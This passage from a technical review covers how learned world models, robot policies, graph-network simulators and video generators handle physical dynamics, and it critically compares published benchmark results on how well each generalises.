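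The results in the table are also less favorable to the engine than the paper's conclusion is. On five blocks, the pretrained AlexNet beat the engine by more than 22 points. Much of that gap probably comes from the human-like noise, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues didn't report how the engine did without it on three or five blocks, which a robot's designer would want to know. The researchers also helped the engine by giving its vision system three views of each tower, extending that system to count blocks, and rescaling the engine's random forces to suit the count.

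### Choosing an action in a puzzle

A network that judges whether a tower will fall only has to output one number, but an agent must choose among thousands of possible moves. It can score the moves directly from the image or use a model to predict the result of each.

PHYRE is a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles that Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues at Facebook released in 2019. In the simpler version, the player adds one ball to a scene so that two given objects end up touching once the objects start moving. This version has 25 puzzle templates with 100 variations each, and the score, from 0 to 100, rewards solving a puzzle in few attempts. The researchers trained a network to look at a scene and a proposed ball and predict whether the ball would solve the puzzle. It scored 77.6 on new variations of familiar templates, against 13.7 for random attempts, and 36.8 on templates left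 out of training, against 13.0. So some of what the network learned carried over to new templates, but its score fell by more than half.

Adding a learned model of the dynamics changed this surprisingly little. In *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*, Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict how a PHYRE scene would develop and to judge the result. A version that worked from pixels scored 80.0 on familiar templates and 40.3 on new ones. The gain on new templates is well within the variation between choices of test templates. An agent with PHYRE's own engine could simulate different balls before acting until one worked, but it would have the exact rules of its world, which no robot has.

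In the Virtual Tools game, from Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2020), the player picks one of three objects and drops it into the scene, for example to knock a ball into a goal. Their planning agent tried placements in a noisy version of the game's engine, acted when one looked promising, and learned from failures. Across 20 varied levels, it needed about as few attempts as people did. A network that had practised on other levels and then learned from its own failed attempts did much worse. This result favours planning, though the planning agent again had access to the game's own physics.

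In block construction, how an agent represents a scene seems to matter, as well as whether it plans. Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) gave agents tasks such as building a shelter over obstacles. Agents designed around objects and their relations outperformed less structured ones and coped better with larger scenes. On the hardest problems, agents that also used a model to search ahead outperformed those that acted without searching.

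### Robot policies trained by imitation

In 2025 and 2026, the same dispute moved to robotics. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts VLAs with *world action models*, which start from a video-generating network and learn to predict future observations along with actions.

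Builders of a VLA usually start with a network trained on images and text from the web. They then train it on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, give the usual objective, which is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

log π(a(t), …, a(t+H) | h(t), c)

Here π is the policy, h(t) is what the robot has observed and done so far, c is the instruction, and a(t) to a(t+H) are the actions the demonstrator took next. This rewards copying the demonstrator, so a network can learn to copy careful grasps without having to predict what a careless one would do to a glass.

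Demonstrations are also expensive, because each must match the body of a particular robot. RT-1, an early large policy, learned from about 130,000 episodes on 13 robots. The Open X-Embodiment collection pools more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. In *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) point out that even this is tiny compared with the amount of human activity on video, which shows what people did but not which motor commands would make a robot do the same.

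Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tried to get around the shortage with π0.5 (2025). The company trained this model on about 400 hours of demonstrations from mobile robots, along with data from other kinds of robot and captioned images and questions from the web. It then tested the model in homes that were not in the training data. With training data from about 100 locations, the model did roughly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. The web data helped most with unfamiliar kinds of object.

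*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei and the University of Toronto, reports a similar improvement in simulation. It uses LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes familiar tasks by varying the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. π0.5 scored 85.7% overall, compared with 69.4% for its predecessor, π0. When the robot started in a different pose, π0.5 scored 77.5% and π0 scored 40.8%. Both policies had scored above 90% on the unchanged tasks, so most of the difference appeared only when the tasks were changed.

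Broad training clearly makes direct policies more robust. But a drawer in a new kitchen slides much like one in a familiar kitchen, and none of LIBERO-Plus's seven changes alters mass, friction or gravity. A policy can do well on these tests using dynamics it has already learned, so they provide little evidence about whether it could handle a drawer that sticks.

### Adding a forecast

World action models are an attempt to give policies better dynamics without anyone writing them down. NVIDIA's DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe, is a network with 14 billion parameters built on an existing video generator. Its prediction splits into two parts:

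p(frames, actions | past) = p(frames | past) × p(actions | frames, past)

One network both forecasts what the robot's camera will see and finds movements that would produce those frames. Training on web video has already taught it to make such forecasts for many scenes, and finding the movements is the easier problem. After the robot carries out a short batch of actions, real camera images replace the predicted frames, so errors in the forecast don't build up from one batch to the next.

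Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied demonstrations with a two-armed robot and tested it in new places with new objects. On familiar kinds of task it completed 62.2% of the steps on average, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA, even though that VLA had also trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. On tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%. VLAs without the earlier training on other robots scored below 1% on these tasks.

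Those percentages give credit for partial progress. On a different, single-armed robot, DreamZero made 49% progress on new tasks but finished only 22.5% of its attempts, while two VLAs finished 12.5% and 7.5%. DreamZero is also several times larger than those VLAs, so the forecast may not explain the whole difference. The VLAs often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction, as we'd expect from policies trained mostly on demonstrations of picking things up.

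Tests outside NVIDIA gave a less one-sided result. On LIBERO-Plus, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 scored 85.7%, ahead of both world action models they ran, which scored 82.2% and 80.3%. On a benchmark with a two-armed robot, the world action model LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 71.6% to 55.8%, averaged over the seven kinds of change. But it had also led by 92.1% to 78.4% before anything changed, so both models lost a similar number of points. LingBot-VA did well with new lighting, noise and clutter but scored only 28.9% with a new camera angle and 36.2% with a new starting pose.

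World action models were also slower, taking between 300 milliseconds and 5.2 seconds to produce a batch of actions, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5. But some needed much less training on robots. The one that scored 82.2% learned from only 185 demonstrations on top of its video training.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared how the two kinds of policy behave and found that world action models often moved the right object further towards its goal and disturbed other objects less. It calls this evidence associative rather than causal, and notes that the tests covered only simulated tasks and publicly available models. *OpenWAM* (2026), which describes an open framework for building world action models, notes that existing systems often differ in several design choices at once, which makes those choices hard to compare. To find out what the forecast itself contributes, researchers have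 to keep everything else the same.

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, a Samsung-led team (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of one network with different objectives. On tasks like those in training, every added prediction task made the policy worse than plain imitation did. On LIBERO-Plus, adding video prediction raised success from 77.96% to 81.22%. Most of the gain came on tasks where the camera changed, with success rising by 13 points. Success did not improve when the robot's starting pose or the layout of objects changed. Video prediction also made the network slightly better at predicting demonstrators' actions in held-out recordings from real robots.

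Tang and colleagues also trained the network to predict future frames *from the robot's actions*, the closest of their objectives to the transition function F. This gave only a marginal gain on LIBERO-Plus. They suggest that with limited data a network can lower the prediction loss through shortcuts specific to the dataset, without learning dynamics that transfer.

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a network to test whether a robot needs a video forecast while it acts or whether forecasting only helps during training. Both versions learned to predict video, but only one used a forecast when choosing actions.

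| Success rate | Forecast while acting | Forecast only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.90% | 5.90% |

As the last two rows show, the version that forecasts learned to do most of the new tasks from videos that included no record of the motor commands, but both versions nearly always failed without those videos.

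The robot's policy seems to depend more on the rough order of events than on having an accurate picture of the outcome to copy. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the forecast after a single step, while the future frames were still pure noise, the policy kept almost all of its advantage. When Tang and colleagues mixed noise into the predicted frames, the robot's actions changed by less than 1%. But swapping the order of the predicted frames cut success in changed scenes by 24 to 32 points.

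This appears to conflict with the report by Ye and colleagues that DreamZero carries out whatever its video shows, and that most of its failures begin as errors in the video. Both findings could be true if the video and the actions come from the same internal computation. Misreading the scene would then cause errors in both, even if the robot didn't use the finished frames to choose its actions.

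*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) also found that learning to predict the future works better than learning actions alone, although no single design was best in every case. None of these gains comes from a test that changes the physical rules, so they are much weaker evidence that forecasting gives policies a general grasp of dynamics than that it makes them more robust.

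A separate model can also help a direct policy by choosing among its proposals. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight action sequences and a learned world model picked one. Success rose from 65% to 77% on 16 familiar tasks and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar objects, but stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or motions. A perfect physics engine choosing among the same proposals couldn't have helped much on those tasks, because the policy rarely proposed a sequence that worked.

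### Does a capable policy already contain a model?

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it without an internal representation. Richens and colleagues' theorem contradicts this for any agent that is good enough at long tasks. The theorem assumes the finite, fully observed environment described earlier and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The agent must also come within a fraction δ of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to n sub-goals.

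We can infer an agent's model from its choices. Suppose we want to know the probability P that a certain push makes a mug stop within reach. We ask the agent to make that push ten times and aim for either at most k successes or more than k, committing to one of these goals with its first action. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so an ideal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. From this switch, we can infer that about three pushes in ten succeed.

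This also explains the error bound. Each push counts as two sub-goals, setting up the push and getting the required result, and the opening commitment adds one more, so N pushes need n = 2N + 1. Substituting this into the bound gives

error ≤ √[ P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ]

For a perfect agent, δ is 0, and the limit is the standard deviation of the fraction of pushes that succeed in N tries. An agent that can handle longer goals reveals a more accurate model because it has to distinguish between odds that are closer together.

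Richens and colleagues tried the method on trained agents. It recovered accurate models even from agents that badly violated the assumption of competence on every goal, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes showed that the result still holds for agents that randomize their actions, provided δ is below one half, but with a looser limit on the error. For a fifty-fifty event, 25 pushes and δ = 0.1, the limit rises from about 0.11 to about 0.19.

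This is harder to apply to the robots above because camera images don't show the whole state. The theorem also assumes competence, so it doesn't show that a policy which fails at new tasks has a good model of them. With ten pushes and δ = 0.9, the error limit for a fifty-fifty event is 0.5, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Rare events are a problem even for good agents. If a push breaks a glass 1% of the time, then with 25 pushes and δ = 0.1 the limit is about 2 percentage points, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard while behaving as though the glass never broke.

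The theorem therefore supports the claim that a sufficiently capable agent has a model, in the sense that its choices contain enough information to reconstruct one. The agent doesn't need a separate component that predicts the future, and nobody needs to have written the dynamics. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, and so would an agent that plans with a physics engine. The engine's dynamics can be run directly, but in a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, extracting a model from the table would mean recovering 10 million transition probabilities, each through its own series of queries.

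## Learned simulators with objects, interactions or equations built in

A learned simulator runs step by step like a physics engine, but it learns the rule for computing each step from training data. Its designers specify only a general structure, such as the assumption that the world consists of objects that push on each other.

### One function for every pair

Most of these simulators are *graph networks*, which represent each object as a point, called a node, and each possible interaction as a line between two nodes, called an edge.

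One of the simplest is the interaction network, from Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*. It starts with a vector, or list of numbers, for each object, giving its position, velocity, mass and so on. A small neural network, f_R, takes the vectors of two objects and outputs the effect of one on the other. The program runs f_R on every pair and adds up the effects on each object. A second small network, f_O, uses the total to update that object:

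e(j→i) = f_R(o_j, o_i, r_ji)

o_i(t+1) = f_O(o_i(t), Σ_j e(j→i), x_i)

Here o_i is the vector for object i, r_ji describes the relation between objects j and i (such as the stiffness of a spring joining them), and x_i covers outside influences such as gravity. Neither function contains a law of motion at first, and training adjusts both until the predicted velocities match recorded ones. In one set of training scenes, balls bounced around a box, and each ball hit something on fewer than 1% of the steps. So f_R had to learn to output almost nothing for most pairs and a sharp push for a pair in contact.

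Three balls make 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, because the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A count separately. Six balls make 6 × 5 = 30. To go from three balls to six, the program runs the same learned function f_R 30 times instead of 6, and there is nothing new to learn. A network that takes the whole scene as one fixed-length list can't do this. If each ball needs four numbers, a network built for three balls has 12 inputs and none for a fourth ball. Adding up the effects also makes the order of the objects irrelevant, and it matches Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on an object add.

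Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues trained one network on six bodies attracting each other by gravity and tested it on three and twelve. They trained another on six bouncing balls and tested it on three and nine. They report that the networks handled the new numbers of objects without retraining and could simulate thousands of steps, although trained only on single steps.

Sharing f_R doesn't help with new kinds of pairs. If every ball in training weighs between 1 and 5 kg, the network can't be relied on to predict how a 100 kg ball will move, however many balls are in the scene.

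### New rooms and longer bodies

In *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics*, Chang, Ullman and colleagues (2016) independently developed nearly the same design as the interaction network and called it the Neural Physics Engine. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum had co-written the case for explicit physics with Lake, but here they let a network learn the rules. The main difference between the two designs is that the Neural Physics Engine considers only objects within 3.5 ball radii when it predicts a ball's motion, much as an ordinary engine first checks which objects are close enough to collide.

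The model was trained on worlds of three, four and five balls and tested on worlds of six, seven and eight. Its errors in predicted velocity were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those of two less structured networks. After training in rectangular and L-shaped rooms, it could also predict bounces in rooms with a protruding wall or free-standing obstacles. The walls were made of small blocks, so the objects near a ball in a new room were much like those near a ball in a familiar one.

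The network was trained only to predict motion, but it could also estimate mass without further training, the kind of reuse Lake and colleagues wanted. Chang and colleagues gave the balls masses of 1, 5 or 25, hid one ball's mass, ran the network with each of the three values, and picked the value that best predicted the collision. This value was correct about 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

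Chang and colleagues attribute these results to the design, which they say makes the test data resemble the training data. This seems right, and it means that the tests covered new combinations of familiar pairs, not unfamiliar values. Much of the network's accuracy also depended on the distance limit. Without it, the network's errors were about ten times larger, and it did no better than the less structured networks. Ignoring distant objects is reasonable for billiard balls but not for magnets or planets.

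The Neural Physics Engine was also tested on parts of the bouncing-ball test proposed by Lake and colleagues, and it passed them. It couldn't be tested on tilting the box, because the engine's researchers had set gravity and friction to zero.

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Heess and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Networks as Learnable Physics Engines for Inference and Control*, applied the idea to jointed bodies, with a node for each rigid part and an edge for each joint. One body was a swimmer, a chain of links that wriggles through a fluid. They trained a network on swimmers with 3 to 6, 8 and 9 links and tested it on swimmers with 7 and 10 to 15. Its 100-step predictions were accurate for 7 and 10 links and gradually worsened from 11 to 15.

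They then used the network to plan movements that would bring the swimmer's head to a target. With 6 to 10 links, it did about as well as a planner that used the true simulator. It did worse with 3 to 5 links and with 11 to 15. Swimmers with 3 to 5 links were in the training data, so unfamiliar lengths can't fully explain the worse results.

The graph network's advantage depended on the body having repeated parts. For a pendulum, which has almost none, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Training one network on several bodies together usually worked, but adding Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, made the network's predictions worse.

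Sanchez-Gonzalez, Heess and colleagues also tested pendulums whose length was hidden from the network. After observing 20 steps in which motors pushed the pendulums, a version of the network designed to infer hidden properties predicted their motion well. Its predictions were very poor if the motors stayed off during those steps. A physics engine would need the same kind of experiment if the pendulum's length were unknown.

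### From balls to water and cloth

A single vector can describe a ball but not a crumpling shirt, so *Flexible Neural Representation for Physics Prediction* (Mrowca, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) represented each object as a set of particles joined by learned relations. Considering every pair of particles quickly becomes impractical, since 300 particles make 89,700 ordered pairs. The paper therefore grouped the particles into a tree, so that the effect of a push on one corner of an object could reach the rest through a few larger groups.

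After training on simple shapes such as cubes and spheres, their network made plausible predictions for a rabbit and a teddy bear. After training on collisions between two or three objects, it could simulate a falling tower of five blocks. But the tower fell too fast, and objects jittered when they should have been still. The training scenes had contained only fast-moving objects, and adding some objects at rest removed the jitter. An ordinary physics engine applies the same force laws to moving and resting objects, but this network had to learn from examples how objects behave at rest.

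Mrowca and colleagues also changed the stiffness of some relations to make a pyramid that was half rigid and half soft, which the network's training simulator couldn't simulate. The network predicted how the pyramid would fall. They had no correct answer to compare this with, so the result shows flexibility but is little evidence of accuracy.

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, used one network design to simulate water, sand and a sticky substance they called goop. Most simulators need a separate model for each. Their graph joins only particles within a fixed distance of each other, and the program redraws it at every step as the particles move.

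Within each step, the network passes effects along the edges several times, because one round reaches only immediate neighbours. In a stack of five blocks, the effect of the top block's weight takes four rounds to reach the bottom block. Game engines go through contacts repeatedly for the same reason. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues found that the number of rounds was one of the two main influences on long-term accuracy. Their networks could simulate at least ten times as many particles as they had trained on.

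Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, replaced loose particles with a mesh, a net of connected points that engineers use to model surfaces and structures. Their network learned to predict how cloth moves, structures bend and air flows. It ran 10 to 100 times faster than the simulators that produced its training data, which is a practical reason to train a network even when the equations are already known.

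When objects made of meshes collide, two large flat faces can touch in the middle while all their corners are far apart, so a network that joins only nearby corners can miss the contact. *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (2022) describes a solution called FIGNet, which adds edges between whole faces. It also gives each object one extra node joined to all its corners, so that an effect can cross a large object quickly.

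### How errors grow in a rollout

Every learned simulator makes a small error at each step, and in a rollout that error becomes part of the next input. Suppose that each step adds a new error d and multiplies the existing error E by a factor k:

E(t+1) = kE(t) + d

If k is 1, the error after 1,000 steps is 1,000d. If k is 1.01, the error is about 2.1 million times d. If friction or stickiness damps out differences and k is 0.99, the error levels off at about 100d.

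In two-dimensional tests by Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, a learned simulator's squared error for a single step was almost the same for water and goop, at 2.8 and 2.9 billionths. Over full rollouts, it was 17.4 thousandths for water and 1.9 thousandths for goop. The water rollouts were longer, at up to 1,000 steps compared with 400 for goop, but water also splashes chaotically while goop settles. A low single-step error is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict far ahead.

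This also applies to engines, as in the pool-ball example. A learned simulator has a further problem, because d doesn't stay constant. The network trained on correct states, so once its errors push the water into a slightly impossible arrangement, its input is outside the training range and its next error is likely to be larger.

The usual remedy is to add noise in training. Suppose a particle is moving at 1.00 m/s and should keep that speed. The training program changes the input to 1.02 m/s but still scores the network on whether its prediction leads back to 1.00 m/s. The network often has enough information to make this correction because it also receives the particle's earlier velocities and its neighbours' positions. This training lowers k, and it keeps d from rising, because the imperfect states in a rollout now resemble the training data.

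Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues report that adding noise to the training data was the other main influence on long-term accuracy. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues had found a much weaker effect in 2016, perhaps because they added noise to only 20% of the data and phased it out early in training. The noise made their rollouts look slightly more realistic and reduced the drift of stationary objects, but made no clear difference to the measured error. Training with noise also can't make a chaotic scene predictable if its starting state isn't known precisely enough.

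### Equations built into training

Graph networks have interactions between objects built in but must learn the physical laws, whereas a *physics-informed neural network* is trained using those laws. *Generalizable and Fast Surrogates* (Habich, Mohammad and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a soft robot arm with five joints, each bent by inflating rubber bellows with air.

They began with a first-principles model, meaning written equations for gravity, inertia, stiffness and friction. They fitted its unknown constants to 15 minutes of recordings from the robot. Then they trained a network to satisfy the equations by minimising the average of

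| dx̂/dt − f(x̂, u, c) |²

Here x̂ is the state that the network predicts, u is the set of air pressures, and c is the robot's condition (any extra mass at its tip and the tilt of its base). The first term is how fast the predicted state changes, and f is the rate of change given by the equations. The training program can compare the two rates at any chosen values, so the network can train for a 200-gram load without anyone attaching one to the robot.

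The third model was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It learned only from the same 15 minutes of recordings, all made with no extra mass and an upright base. More than two months later, after replacing some cracked bellows, Habich and colleagues tested the three models with four masses and three tilts. The heaviest mass was about 20% of the robot's own.

| Model | Time to predict 20 ms of motion | Accuracy in new conditions |
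|---|---|---|
| First-principles equations | 15 to 19 ms | Best |
| Physics-informed network | 0.04 ms | Slightly worse than the equations |
| Recurrent network | 0.07 ms | Position error more than doubled with 200 g and a tilted base |

Solving the equations is slow because the solution becomes unstable unless each time step is very short, so 20 milliseconds of motion takes 200 to 1,000 steps. That is too slow for a controller that has to compare many possible plans. The physics-informed network makes the same prediction in one step, which let the controller replan about 19 times a second. But control improved only modestly. The arm's average error was 7.4% lower than with a simple controller that had no model, and the simple controller did better in two of the nine conditions.

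The comparison of accuracy was also uneven. Habich and colleagues gave the physics-informed network the mass and tilt as inputs. The recurrent network had neither input and was trained on only one combination, so it could not learn the effect of a heavier load. They argue that recording every combination is unrealistic because, even with two values per property, each added property doubles the number of datasets. That is a fair point about recordings, but a plain network could also learn from simulations that use the equations to cover many combinations. They didn't run that test, which would have shown whether having the equations in the loss matters.

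In either case the generality comes from the written equations. The physics-informed network is a fast copy of an engine, so it will also miss any effect the equations leave out, such as a slow leak in a bellows. Engineers can instead keep the equations and train a second model to correct their errors.

### Objects and infant-level concepts

These simulators all start from known states. PLATO, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, instead starts from video. It also receives masks showing which pixels in each frame belong to which object, and the identity of each object from frame to frame. One network compresses each object's pixels into 16 numbers, and an interaction network with a memory then predicts those numbers for the next frame.

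PLATO was trained on 300,000 short videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding. It was then tested with the same infant-based method as ADEPT, which compares prediction errors on impossible and possible events. The impossible videos were made by splicing together frames from possible ones, so that no single frame showed that an event was impossible. A second network, trained for comparison, compressed the whole picture into one code with as many numbers as all of PLATO's object codes combined.

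| Concept | PLATO | One code for the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects move along unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia: objects don't change direction without cause | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence: objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep features such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The percentages are how often the impossible videos produced the larger error, and chance is 50%. PLATO still averaged 75% when trained on only 50,000 videos, about 28 hours of viewing. Without retraining, it scored between 77% and 97% on three kinds of test from the ADEPT videos, which included unfamiliar shapes such as rabbits and bowling pins.

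This is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects helps a network learn, since the comparison network was at least as large. But PLATO was given the correct masks, so the result doesn't show that a network can find the objects by itself. The masks alone weren't enough, since PLATO performed at chance before its prediction network was trained. In preliminary work, its builders found a much smaller advantage for object codes when the training videos closely resembled the tests. Built-in structure may therefore matter most when training data is limited or unlike the test. V-JEPA, a later video model with no built-in objects, has also done well on tests of this kind.

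### The CLEVRER dispute

CLEVRER pairs videos of colliding objects with four types of question: what happened, why it happened, what will happen next, and what would have happened if an object had been missing. Early neural networks could answer the first type but did badly on the other three. Hybrid systems did better. Their networks find the objects and predict their motion, and a hand-written program then works through the logic of the question.

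In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) outperformed the hybrids with Aloe, a network that has no hand-written logic or separate simulator. Another network, trained without labels, first divides each frame into objects. Aloe then uses *attention*. For each object, it calculates how relevant every other object and every word of the question is, and combines their information, weighted by relevance. During training, it also has to fill in objects that the researchers have hidden.

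| Correct answers | What happened | Why | What next | What if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DR (hybrid) | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL (hybrid) | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| Aloe with a grid of image patches instead of objects | 74.9% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% |

Ding and colleagues also applied Aloe, with its design unchanged, to a test of tracking hidden objects and a test of causal reasoning. Using NS-DR for tracking would require rewriting its logic. This is strong evidence that hand-written reasoning was unnecessary for these tasks and made the hybrids harder to reuse.

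The best argument for built-in structure is in the last row of the table, where Aloe without objects did worse than both hybrids on every type of question. Attention also resembles an interaction network, since it applies one shared function to every pair and adds up the results. So Aloe's success counts more against written logic and a separate simulator than against objects and interactions.

Aloe was also trained on the correct answers to thousands of questions of the same four types, so we can't tell from its scores whether it could answer a new type, such as what would happen if one object were twice as heavy. A simulator with a mass setting could at least produce an answer to that question.

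### Choosing and measuring the state

In *Learning to Represent Mechanics via Long-term Extrapolation and Interpolation*, Ehrhardt, Monszpart and colleagues (2017) object to another part of the design, the need for people to choose what goes into the state. Even for two colliding balls, someone has to decide whether to include size, elasticity and friction. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a network to form its own internal state from four frames of a ball rolling in a bowl and predict where the ball would go. They compared it with the Neural Physics Engine, which received the ball's true state instead of images.

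After 20 steps in a round bowl, the average error was 3.0 pixels for their network and 2.6 for the Neural Physics Engine. In bowls of varying shape, their network had the lower error, 2.5 pixels compared with 3.2. Hand-picking the state also caused a problem when the researchers added the ball's spin to the Neural Physics Engine's inputs and outputs. Its predictions became worse, although spin affects how a ball rolls.

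After 40 steps, their network's error rose to 29.7 pixels in the round bowl, compared with 6.0 for the Neural Physics Engine. But their network had trained on only the first 20 steps, and a version trained on all 40 had an error of 5.0 pixels. A learned state can therefore be as accurate as a chosen one over the number of steps used in training, but may fail soon afterwards. The test also involved a single ball, so the Neural Physics Engine could not benefit from its main feature, the shared function for pairs of objects.

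The most practical objection to learned simulators is that they need data that cameras don't provide. A video of water pouring from a jug doesn't record the position of each particle. Mrowca and colleagues acknowledged that their network couldn't be used with images until someone found a way to infer the particles from them.

Researchers have since solved part of this problem for solid objects. *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) describes a version of FIGNet that needs much less memory and can start from photographs. A neural network called a NeRF turns pictures of a real scene from several cameras into an editable 3D model, and the simulator predicts how the objects in it will move. *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) extends this to scenes with hundreds of objects and up to 1.1 million nodes. Its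 simulator, SDF-Sim, stores each shape as a function that gives the distance from any point to the object's surface, which reduces the computation needed to find contacts. The reported errors are for rollouts of 50 steps, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over longer predictions.

These systems get shapes and positions from cameras, but not mass or friction, which a robot would still have to measure by pushing things. They also learned their dynamics in simulation, like nearly every network in this section. The main exception is Sanchez-Gonzalez, Heess and colleagues' model of a real robot arm, whose joint sensors record its state directly. A network trained only on an engine's output can run faster than the engine, but its training data contains no information about the engine's errors.

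## Do video models trained only to predict follow physical laws outside their training data?

Ordinary video shows how real objects behave, including behavior that physics engines get wrong, and it is far more plentiful than measurements of position and velocity. A video world model learns from the images alone, without object masks, particles or equations, so it best tests whether a network can learn physics just by predicting what comes next. Researchers can examine the network with probes or, more simply, measure the motion in the videos it produces.

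### How a video model learns to predict

A second of high-definition video contains more than 60 million numbers, too many to predict directly. Developers therefore start with an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress a video and restore it. The compressed version, called a *latent*, has far fewer numbers and usually fewer frames. A typical autoencoder turns 24 frames into 6. A separate, larger network learns to predict the latent of the next frames, and the autoencoder turns that prediction back into pictures.

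Many current models train the larger network by *flow matching*. Let z₀ be the latent of the true continuation and ε a block of random noise of the same size. The training program picks a noise level σ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

z(σ) = (1 − σ)z₀ + σε

The network receives this mixture, the value of σ and the *conditions*, which are the opening frames and often a text prompt. It outputs v, its estimate of the difference between the noise and the true latent, and the loss is

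L = ‖v − (ε − z₀)‖²

If one number in the latent has a true value of 3, the noise is −1 and σ is 0.5, then the mixture is 1 and the correct output, v, is −4. Subtracting σv from the mixture recovers the true value: 1 − 0.5 × (−4) = 3. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and applies this kind of correction in steps. *Diffusion*, a slightly older method, works in much the same way but uses a different formula for the mixture.

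Like the loss used for block towers, this formula has no term for mass or gravity. If every training video showed balls falling upwards, the same formula would train the network to draw them that way. But the loss can still reward getting the physics right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* that the network with the lowest possible loss outputs the average of the right answers over every continuation that fits the conditions. If the opening frames fix what happens next, there is only one such continuation, and a perfect predictor has to show the motion that the law produces.

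That guarantee covers only the kinds of scene in the training videos. A network that relies on shortcuts can have the same low loss as one that has learned the physical laws, so researchers have to test networks on other kinds of scene to tell the two apart.

A video model also has no separate state x(t). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, explain that large video generators in effect treat the preceding frames as the state. No variable holds a ball's speed, so the network has to infer it from those frames. They add that text prompts make it harder to test whether a model has learned physics. When an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have predicted the fall from the scene, or the prompt may have asked for it.

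### Familiar laws at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided that problem by prompting with opening frames and no text. They also used worlds simple enough that the right answer was clear. A two-dimensional physics engine produced videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball moving sideways as it fell. The model received the first three of each video's 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

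The training balls had speeds between 1 and 4 and radii between 0.7 and 1.5, in the engine's units. Some test videos used new values inside those ranges, and others used balls that were faster, slower, larger or smaller than any in training.

Video models tested on motion at constant speed, one of the simplest physical laws, were much less accurate outside the ranges they were trained on. Inside those ranges, the smallest model had an average speed error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. A model about 14 times larger, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured on perfect videos. Outside the ranges, the same large model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More videos didn't reliably help. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The autoencoder can't explain the high errors,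 since it compressed and restored videos of these events with almost no loss of accuracy.

The model made most of its errors outside the range of its training data. When Kang and colleagues removed a block of speeds from the middle of the collision data, the model handled the missing combinations about as well as familiar ones, but it made large errors on combinations outside the range. With a single ball, a wide gap inside the range also caused errors. A model trained only on speeds near 1 and near 4 tended to shift a medium-speed ball's speed towards one or the other, and narrowing the gap mostly fixed this.

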